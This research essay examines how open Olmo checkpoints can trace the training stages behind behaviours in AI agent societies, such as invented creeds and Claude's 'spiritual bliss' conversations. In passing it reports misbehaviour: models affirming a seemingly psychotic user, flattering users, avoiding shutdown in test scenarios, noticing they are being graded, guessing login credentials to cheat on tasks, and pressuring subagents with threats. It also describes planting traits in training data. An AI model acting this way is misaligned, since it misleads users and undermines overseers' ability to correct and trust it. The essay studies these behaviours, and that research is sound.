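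Much of that success may come from refusals, since a method that correctly predicts a drop in refusals will get much of the ranking right. The method also doesn't account for what the model would have written on its own, which is why it failed on the HH-RLHF pairs that lowered Olmo's safety-related values.

In a later Goodfire study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made predictions about narrower topics and styles. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the SFT and preference data from Olmo 3 Instruct. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic or style. They grouped the features into 814 clusters and compared how often each cluster was active in preferred and rejected responses.

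Across clusters, these differences explained 90 percent of the variation in how the model's responses changed after DPO (R² = 0.9). For changes limited to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58 percent. One cluster covers Jewish and Christian scripture, doctrine and worship, and the researchers' viewer shows where in the data the preferred responses contain more or less of this material. That cluster would be a good place to start tracing a religious creed. But the researchers tested their predictions on prompts from the same preference data, so the predictions could be less accurate for a long conversation among agents.

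This approach can also reveal content that nobody would think to look for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes fan-fiction preference pairs in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and nearby fish die from the smell. The preferred responses describe the scene in detail, and the rejected ones are refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. If a society of agents began to retell this story, an observer who didn't know the data might mistake it for a myth the agents had invented.

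Pretraining data is too large to score document by document. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used a sample of 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data. They estimated how much each document affected the model's answers, using a method called influence functions. Answers to SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, depended unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. When they made Olmo 3 unlearn the most influential literary documents, its SocialIQA score fell more than when it unlearned random ones. This is some causal evidence that the literary documents affected the score, although making a finished model forget a text is different from never training it on that text.

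### Some example always comes first

Sun and colleagues point out that none of these rankings shows why the training examples that opposed a change failed to prevent it. For example, after DPO, Olmo affirmed the beliefs of a user who seemed to be psychotic. The highest-scoring preference pair favored going along with a request, which seems to explain the change, but the lowest-scoring pair favored a refusal.

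Goodfire's ranking has the same pattern. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, with scores from −0.57 to −0.63, the preferred response declined and the rejected one complied. These scores are as far from zero as those of the top five, yet the model became more compliant. Some pair would rank first even if DPO had no effect on the behavior, so a striking example at the top of the list is weak evidence.

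The average over all pairs is more informative because it includes the opposing examples. A researcher tracing a creed should also repeat the ranking with matched control messages that contain no creed. If the same pairs rank highest, the agents probably learned a general style from them.

### Retraining on altered preference data

Goodfire tested its ranking by changing the DPO data and repeating the stage from the same SFT checkpoint.

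| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out 4 of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not lower scores on tests of mathematics and following instructions. Since 8 percent of the data accounted for most of the behavior, the ranking clearly found pairs that affect it. Leaving out four teacher models also had a large effect, which supports looking at teachers first. But this also removes everything else they taught, so it shows where the behavior came from but not which of the models' habits mattered.

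Bhalla and colleagues had more mixed results. They planted traits in Olmo 3's data by rewriting 5 percent of the SFT responses and making new preference pairs for 5 percent of the DPO prompts. When the planted topic was goblins, about half of the model's answers to benchmark questions mentioned goblins. They then tried several ways to stop the model from learning a trait, including removing the relevant data and penalizing the trait in the reward. Most of these methods greatly reduced the planted traits.

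Traits that were already in the data proved harder to remove. The researchers tried to prevent four that depended on the kind of prompt, such as praising users who ask nonsensical physics questions and writing questionable fan fiction. Of the four, only inventing web links fell by a statistically significant amount. Even after they removed the fan-fiction examples from the DPO data, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. A creed that becomes common at DPO could likewise come from SFT, and then removing the DPO pairs would not get rid of it.

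Some behaviors may not come from particular examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports an experiment that trained the midtraining checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B on small samples of the Think SFT data. Many broad behaviors that normally appear with SFT also appeared when the sample contained only code or only reasoning problems. The best guess in the post is that SFT shifts the model into an assistant-like mode that brings these behaviors with it. Refusal was the main exception and depended much more on specific examples.

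This suggests a quick test for a creed that first appears at SFT. If agents still produce it after training on code alone, the creed doesn't require examples about religion or AI, and searching for ones that caused it is probably a waste of time.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

In the largest experiment of this kind, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) altered the base training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in how much text about AI the data contained and what that text described. For one model, they removed documents about AI or hostile nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9 percent of the pretraining data. For others, they added synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters about AIs that behave either badly or well. They then put all the models through SFT and DPO on Olmo 3's Instruct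 data, with some added multiple-choice questions.

The test described situations in which an AI must choose between two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The figures are from a model card by Geodesic Research, the AI safety group that ran the study.

| Text about AI in base training | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
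| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Badly behaved AIs, added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Badly behaved AIs, added in midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Badly behaved AIs, added after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Well-behaved AIs, added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AIs, added in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AIs, added after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |

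What a model reads about AI can therefore affect how it acts as an AI, and SFT and DPO reduce this effect without erasing it. Timing also matters. When text about badly behaved AIs was present throughout base training, the final model behaved better than the ordinary model, but when the text came late, it behaved worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make it easier for later training to target the behavior. The models that received the text throughout also saw about 11 times as much of it as those that received it late, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference.

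The researchers wrote the added documents to match the situations in these questions, which probably made the effects larger. On 1,503 other questions with no matching documents, adding documents about well-behaved AIs throughout training still lowered the base model's rate from 39.6 to 5.9 percent, but adding documents about badly behaved AIs throughout made no difference. Each version was trained only once, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so small differences such as 30.8 against 34.9 percent could be chance. The study did not include reinforcement learning.

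These models would be useful for studying agent societies because they are already trained, and Geodesic Research has published each version after midtraining, SFT and DPO. If agents that had seen little text about AI in base training rarely discussed machine consciousness, while those trained on ordinary web text often did, that would be good evidence that such talk comes partly from what humans have written about AI. The models' context grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens during midtraining, so the 40-message protocol fits every checkpoint from then on. According to the model card, the base models may produce repetitive text, so the screens for loops are essential.

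### Agent posts and human posts

Brach and colleagues tested what happens when text from an agent society becomes training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 Moltbook posts and, as a control, on the same number of Reddit posts. They used three strengths of training and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, which was 36.6 percent before fine-tuning.

| Strength of training | After Moltbook posts | After Reddit posts |
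|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

Most of the fall from 36.6 to 18.7 percent seems to come from training on social media posts of any kind. Without the Reddit control, it would have looked like a danger specific to agent-written text. A judge model's ratings of how well aligned the answers were also fell, from 93 to 80 with Moltbook and to 75 with Reddit at medium strength, but these averages are too uncertain to rank the two. The control matched the number of posts but not their length, so one model may have trained on more text than the other.

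The study did not test whether the Moltbook model had picked up any of the agents' culture. Brach and colleagues have published their fine-tuned models, so a researcher could run the same society on the Moltbook and Reddit models and count mentions of lobsters, molting and "my human". If these were more common with the Moltbook model, it would suggest that one generation of agents can pass culture to another through training data.

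### The same experiment for a society

A researcher could test whether text about religion or AI causes a creed to appear at Olmo 3's Instruct DPO stage by training the released SFT checkpoint separately on each of five versions of the preference data.

| Version of the data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original | Shows the stage effect under the researcher's own setup |
| Without pairs about religion or AI identity | Tests whether these pairs are needed |
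| Without an equal number of other pairs, matched for length and teacher | Shows the effect of removing any data |
| With preferred and rejected responses swapped in the religious and AI pairs | Tests whether the preference matters, rather than the topic |
| With an invented ritual added to 2 percent of the preferred responses | Checks that the experiment can detect planted content |

The last version could follow *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which planted traits in OLMo 2 1B, such as a tendency to mention Italian food, by altering 1.2 to 2.4 percent of the preference data. For the Italian-food examples, it used several rewriting prompts so that the altered responses would not also share a recognizable style. Bhalla and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly teach something the SFT model almost never produces, so the ritual may need to go into the SFT data as well.

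Each version needs several training runs, for example five with 20 societies each. Suppose a creed appears in 15 percent of societies on the SFT checkpoint, 45 percent after DPO on the original data, 43 percent after DPO without the matched pairs, and 22 percent after DPO without the religious and AI pairs. Removing the religious and AI pairs then lowers the rate by 21 points more than removing the matched pairs, which accounts for most of the 30-point increase from DPO. Inserting the same tenet into every society would show whether the religious and AI pairs teach agents to invent creeds or to accept them.

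Crustafarianism was about both religion and AI, so the researcher could remove each topic separately as well as both together. The researcher could also make a version without the 10,000 multi-turn prompts, half of which Ettinger and colleagues label "Self-Talk". The multi-turn prompts make up only 4 percent of the preference data, but they are the part most like a long conversation.

The same design works for midtraining. The researcher would replace religious pages with other pages from the same mix, then repeat SFT and DPO to see whether the difference lasts. This takes more compute, and later stages could hide or reverse the effect, as they did in the study by Tice and colleagues.

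### The missing samples from reinforcement learning

RLVR is the hardest stage to trace. Its prompts are public, but the model learned from its own answers to them, and Bharadwaj and Kirk reported in June 2026 that Ai2 had not released those answers. A researcher who finds that a behavior appears during RLVR therefore can't search the text that training rewarded.

A researcher can approximate that text by taking a published checkpoint from just before the habit appears, having it answer the same prompts many times, and scoring the answers with the same checks and judge model. If solemn answers to a question regularly score higher than plain ones, the reward probably encouraged solemnity. The new answers will differ from the originals, so this shows what the reward tends to favor rather than what it reinforced during training.

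Confirming the cause also requires retraining, for instance without the chat prompts that a language model scores. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating the 21-day extension that produced Olmo 3.1 32B Think would cost about $226,000. Training the 7B model for a few hundred steps would be much cheaper and might be enough to test a habit that appears early in the stage.

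## Judging what carries over to closed frontier models

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, because they don't have its earlier checkpoints or training data. They can study how the finished models behave, and Anthropic has published detailed results on conversations between two copies of Claude. How much an Olmo experiment helps explain those results depends on the exact claim.

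### Claude's conversations with itself

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes open-ended conversations between two copies of the model. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to profuse gratitude, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it emerged "without intentional training for such behaviors".

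Spiritual bliss also appeared in automated tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 percent of those interactions reached it within 50 turns. But when the copies were free to end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, expressing thanks but not becoming spiritual. A simulation that forces agents to write 40 messages may therefore produce an ending that agents free to leave would not reach.

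Average emoji counts can mislead. Across 200 conversations, the spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but 83.5 percent of the conversations had none and one had 2,725, about 91 percent of the total. The share of conversations that contain a symbol is a safer measure of a ritual than the average count.

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 conversations with itself, each 30 turns long and opening with some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

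| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | Single emoji, about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to stop, 55% |

The figure for Haiku's ending is an approximate reading of Anthropic's chart in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of the results. Spiritual bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. With none in 200 conversations, the rate for any one of those models is probably below 1.5 percent, so the change from Opus 4.1 is far too large to be chance.

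The change in topic may be smaller than it looks. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5 percent of Mythos Preview's. But the "uncertainty" in Mythos Preview's conversations is mostly about its own experience, and the model typically opens by asking its partner what being an AI feels like. Introspection was the main topic in roughly another 30 percent, according to the same online summary, so about 80 percent of its conversations may be about the model's inner life under different labels. A researcher comparing Olmo with Claude should label both sets of transcripts with the same definitions.

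Some of this behavior, such as creating myths and rituals, doesn't need a second agent. When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", it often invented a long serial story with recurring characters and ceremonies at round-numbered messages. In one story, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji, similar to the endings of some self-interactions.

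Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) have no section on self-interaction. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the model welfare part of November's card. Anthropic first reported spiritual bliss in this kind of assessment.

The later cards do include some results from snapshots, Anthropic's word for checkpoints. The June card, for example, reports that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training. But the self-interaction comparison covers only finished models, so it can't show when in training Claude's conversational habits appeared.

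### Why two copies might drift toward bliss

Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the bliss state to a small bias that accumulates. When people had ChatGPT reproduce the same image hundreds of times, each copy shifted slightly in one direction until the result was a caricature. A slight leaning toward spiritual talk, too small to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics, could grow the same way when two copies of Claude build on each other's words. Alexander thinks the leaning comes from assistant training. Anthropic presumably pushed Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and Claude filled in the rest of the character as "kind of a hippie".

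Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish discussed this idea in *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, and Bowman thought it was about right. In his account, models learn during fine-tuning to take conversations in a warmer and more curious direction, and 50 rounds of that produce mantras and spiral emoji.

A simple calculation shows how a difference that is hard to see in one reply could matter later. Suppose a judge scores warmth from 0 to 10, and each reply depends on the message before it:

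warmth of reply = *a* + 0.9 × warmth of message

The conversation then levels off at *a* / (1 − 0.9). If it starts at 3 and *a* is 0.4, the first reply scores 3.1 and the conversation levels off at 4. If *a* is 0.6, the first reply scores 3.3 and the conversation levels off at 6. The difference of 0.2 in the first reply grows to 2, and each conversation covers about 96 percent of the distance from its starting score to its final level in 30 turns.

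Compounding can't be the whole explanation, though. In this calculation, warmth either rises throughout a conversation or falls throughout it. But Fish described a series of phases, from ordinary talk about consciousness to speculation, then manic bliss, then calm and near silence. If one bias had kept growing, the copies should have kept becoming more philosophical or more manic. Something else must also change during the conversation, such as how much the agents have left to say.

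Fish was also surprised that this theme dominated the others so much. Bowman had tried to steer conversations toward the apocalyptic prophecy common in transcripts people posted online, but almost never succeeded.

*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, favors the explanation that the state arises from conversation itself. Each turn may make messages simpler, more confident, more about the conversation, or harder to contradict, and "everything is one" is extreme in several of these ways. The post also considers whether Claude prefers the state, or whether the state is a breakdown, perhaps caused by identical copies losing track of who is who.

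A commenter argued for the preference explanation because Claude had described the transcripts as joyful when Anthropic showed them to it. Someone replied that calling a state joyful is different from steering toward it. The early endings also count against preference, since copies that wanted to reach bliss would have had a reason to stay.

An Olmo comparison could test most of these ideas, at least for Olmo.

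| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Slight warmth from assistant training compounds | After SFT or DPO, replies are warmer than the messages they answer, by enough to predict the endings | The checkpoint from the end of pretraining drifts in the same way |
| The model infers a spiritual character from friendly traits | Training on friendly, curious examples with no spiritual content makes spiritual endings more common | The same training makes agents friendlier but no more spiritual |
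| Long conversations in general become simpler and harder to contradict | Every checkpoint moves in this direction | Some checkpoints move in other directions |
| Identical copies lose track of who is who | Pairing two different checkpoints makes the ending rare | The ending is as common as before |

The table omits preference because Olmo's preferences are not evidence of Claude's. The third explanation already seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since different versions of Claude end their conversations in different ways, as do different Olmo checkpoints.

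### What Olmo lacks

Even a clear answer for Olmo might not apply to Claude. The largest Olmo model has 32 billion parameters. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary, notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If a ritual is more common at 32B than at 7B, nobody outside Anthropic can extrapolate that trend to Claude, because they don't know Claude's size.

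Anthropic describes its training data only as a proprietary mix of public web text, other datasets and text generated by models. Olmo 3's web pages end in 2024, while Claude Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026 and Fable 5.1's to June 2026. The two Claude models' training data could therefore include accounts of both spiritual bliss and Crustafarianism. Bowman thinks descriptions of Claude behaving in undesirable ways help cause that behavior. If Fable 5.1 agents founded a church of molting like Crustafarianism, they might be repeating a news story, which Olmo 3 agents could not do.

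The order of the stages is also unknown. According to the system cards, "post-training and fine-tuning" follow pretraining, but the cards don't list the steps. Olmo's DPO stage may have no counterpart in Claude's training, so a finding about that stage may not carry over.

**Character training.** In later training, Anthropic tries to give Claude the values in its constitution, a published document that describes how the company wants the model to behave. In the April 2026 card, Anthropic reports asking Mythos Preview 25 times whether it endorsed this document. Each time, the model said yes in its first sentence but also questioned how much its agreement meant, since training might have produced it. Opus 4.6 raised that doubt in 13 of 25 answers. Mythos Preview also repeatedly doubts its own reports in conversations with itself, so that topic probably comes from a general trait of the finished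 model rather than from two agents interacting.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) shows that this kind of training can have broad effects. The experiments tested older Claude models on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on such dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution, or on stories in which AIs behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

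Olmo's recipe has no counterpart to this stage. The nearest open evidence is from Tice and colleagues, who added stories and articles about AIs to base training. A researcher could add the stage by writing a short constitution for Olmo and training the Instruct SFT checkpoint on documents about it. As a control, they could train a second copy of the checkpoint on equally long documents about a fictional company. If only the agents trained on the constitution documents talked about their own nature, this would show that character documents can have this effect even when they contain no conversations between agents.

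**Reinforcement learning on long tasks.** Olmo 3's reinforcement learning rewards single answers to separate prompts. Claude also learns from long tasks in which it operates a computer or writes software, and it can pick up unintended habits from them. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that some computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in tasks outside the training.

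Long tasks may also affect how agents treat each other. Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes gave curt or "shouty" orders to its subagents, the helper agents it directs. It told one that speed mattered and that it might die. Anthropic suggests that short commands may work better. Training could have produced the habit if it rewarded results and the commands helped to get them, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

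Outsiders also have less control over a closed model than over one with open weights. They can't turn off Fable 5.1's reasoning, so they can't repeat the comparison with empty reasoning blocks. In some settings, safety filters pass requests to a different model. In one security test of coding agents, 95 percent of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1 came from Claude Opus 4.8. A society of Fable agents could therefore include messages from another model, at least when the agents discussed hacking or biology.

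### Showing that a recipe is enough

An open suite can show that a known recipe is enough to produce a behavior. It can also refute a claim about all models, since that takes only one counterexample.

The RL-Zero math model is a good test of the claim that agents drift into spiritual talk only if a developer has deliberately given the model a character. Programs scored all its answers, and no one rewarded it for having a personality. If pairs of agents ended in spiritual talk in 2 of 100 conversations on the Olmo 3 base model and in 30 of 100 on the RL-Zero math model, the claim would be false. One training run is enough to refute it, but not to show that the recipe reliably has this effect.

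The result would not show that Claude's spiritual talk came from training on mathematics, because different training recipes can produce the same behavior.

A negative result supports fewer conclusions. If 300 conversations between Olmo agents contained no spiritual endings, the rate for that checkpoint would probably be below 1 percent. That would refute the claim that every assistant model ends in bliss, but Anthropic's later models are already counterexamples. It would not rule out bliss from Anthropic's training recipe, since Opus 4 reached it.

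### Suggesting a mechanism to test

Open checkpoints can also show how a behavior arises in enough detail to make predictions about a closed model. For example, to test the idea that warmth compounds, the researcher gives each Olmo checkpoint the same 200 messages, chosen to range from cold to very warm, and scores one reply to each. Fitting the equation above to those scores gives a value of *a* for each checkpoint.

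Suppose *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.6 at DPO, but stays at 0.4 when the researcher repeats DPO with pairs whose two responses are equally warm. Preference pairs that slightly favor warmth would then be the cause of the rise in Olmo. The researcher can send the same 200 messages to Claude through its public service, without access to its checkpoints. If the mechanism carries over, Claude's single replies should predict how warm its long conversations become, and a partner that never gets warmer should stop the drift. With Olmo's numbers, a partner whose messages all score 3 would hold the replies at 3.3, whereas two copies talking to each other would climb toward 6.

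If Claude fails these tests, the explanation doesn't carry over. If it passes, compounding warmth becomes a credible explanation for part of its behavior, but we still wouldn't know which kind of training produced the warmth. Training on example conversations or on documents about a constitution could produce the same replies as training on preference pairs.

### Rates, stages and causes in a particular closed model

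Suppose that 5 percent of conversations between Olmo Think agents end in stillness before reinforcement learning and 80 percent do afterward. This result would be no evidence that reinforcement learning also caused spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4.

The effect of a training stage doesn't reliably carry over even between open models from the same institute. DPO made Olmo 3 give in to challenges more often, but it didn't do this to Tülu 3, whose recipe is public and similar. It is even less certain that such an effect would carry over to Claude, because Claude's recipe isn't public and may be less similar.

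The rates of a behavior carry over no more reliably. Spiritual bliss appeared in 32 percent of conversations in Opus 4.1 and in none in the next generation of the same family. Bowman warned against inferring a cause from such changes, because versions of Claude differ in their pretraining data, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of the fine-tuning. Identifying the training stage responsible would require checkpoints from Claude's own training.

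Researchers can at least measure how well results carry over between open models. After finding a stage effect in Olmo 3, they could write down predictions for Tülu 3 and Instella-MoE before testing them, and count how many such predictions come true. If half failed, a similar prediction about Claude would deserve less than 50% confidence, because Claude's training recipe probably differs more from Olmo 3's than the other open models' recipes do.

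### Olmo as a model organism

AI researchers use the term "model organism" for a model in which they can study a behavior under controlled conditions, much as biologists study fruit flies partly to learn about processes that are hard to study in people. The case for using Olmo this way is that comparisons between its versions, such as Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, are much cleaner than any between versions of Claude.

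Bharadwaj and Kirk used Olmo's checkpoints to trace the model's remarks about being tested. They write that it is unclear whether their analysis would generalize to current frontier models, because Olmo's training is quite different. They still consider Olmo a "somewhat natural setting" for studying how such behavior emerges, because nobody built the model to show it.

They also find the high rate of these remarks during SFT less interesting, because the model copied them from its training examples. They consider the increase during RLVR more promising, since it might show how a reward can encourage a habit that nobody demonstrated. The same distinction would help in a study of agent societies. If a creed comes from one teacher model's responses, the finding is mostly about that teacher. A creed that grows under a general kind of reward may also appear in closed models, since their developers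 may be using a similar reward.

One encouraging parallel is that remarks about being tested became more common during Olmo's RLVR stage, and Anthropic reported in its June 2026 card that grader awareness increased during the training of Mythos 5. The Olmo study used harmful requests, while Anthropic measured thoughts about grading in coding tasks, so the two findings are not equivalent. The match was also noticed after both results were known, which makes it weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Still, this kind of agreement would justify looking for the same cause in both models, and it is visible only because Anthropic reported how a behavior changed during training.

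### What developers could disclose

The simplest improvement would be for developers to report self-interaction results by training stage. Anthropic already saves snapshots and, according to its July 2026 card, usually tests several of them when it assesses a model's risks. It could run the same 200 conversations on the base model, a snapshot from the end of each later stage, and the finished model, then publish the topics and endings for each, along with the prompts and the judge's instructions.

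This would cost only about $350 per snapshot at Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With messages of 300 tokens, 200 conversations of 30 turns produce 1.8 million output tokens and use about 26 million input tokens, because the copies reread the transcript.

Secrecy is a more likely obstacle than cost, since a list of stages could reveal something about the training recipe to competitors. A developer could avoid most of that risk by labeling the snapshots only by their order. Readers would still learn whether a habit was already present in the base model, appeared suddenly or grew slowly. Google DeepMind's comparison of SFT-only and finished Gemini models shows that a company can publish a result about one stage without releasing weights.

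Results for interacting agents would fill another gap, since Anthropic acknowledges in the September 2026 card that its automated audit has relatively thin coverage of multi-agent situations.

Outside access would give stronger evidence, because the developer would no longer choose what to measure. A partial precedent is the assessment that METR, an independent evaluator, published in November 2026 using internal Anthropic data. It estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz. But METR was studying the pace of research, not the behavior of checkpoints. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

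A similar arrangement for agent societies could keep the weights inside the company. Outside researchers would send in a frozen protocol, and the developer would run it on its snapshots and return the transcripts. To make the results easier to trust, the developer should list the snapshots before anyone sees a result, so that it can't leave out one with unwelcome results. It should also run the protocol on a public Olmo checkpoint, so that the researchers can repeat that run and check that the developer's setup works as described.

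An older model would be a sensible place to start because its recipe is less valuable to competitors. Snapshots of Claude Opus 4.1 and a 4.5-generation model would be especially useful, since spiritual bliss disappeared between them. If the base models behaved alike and the difference appeared only in later training, the snapshots would show which stage produced it, which no experiment on Olmo could do.
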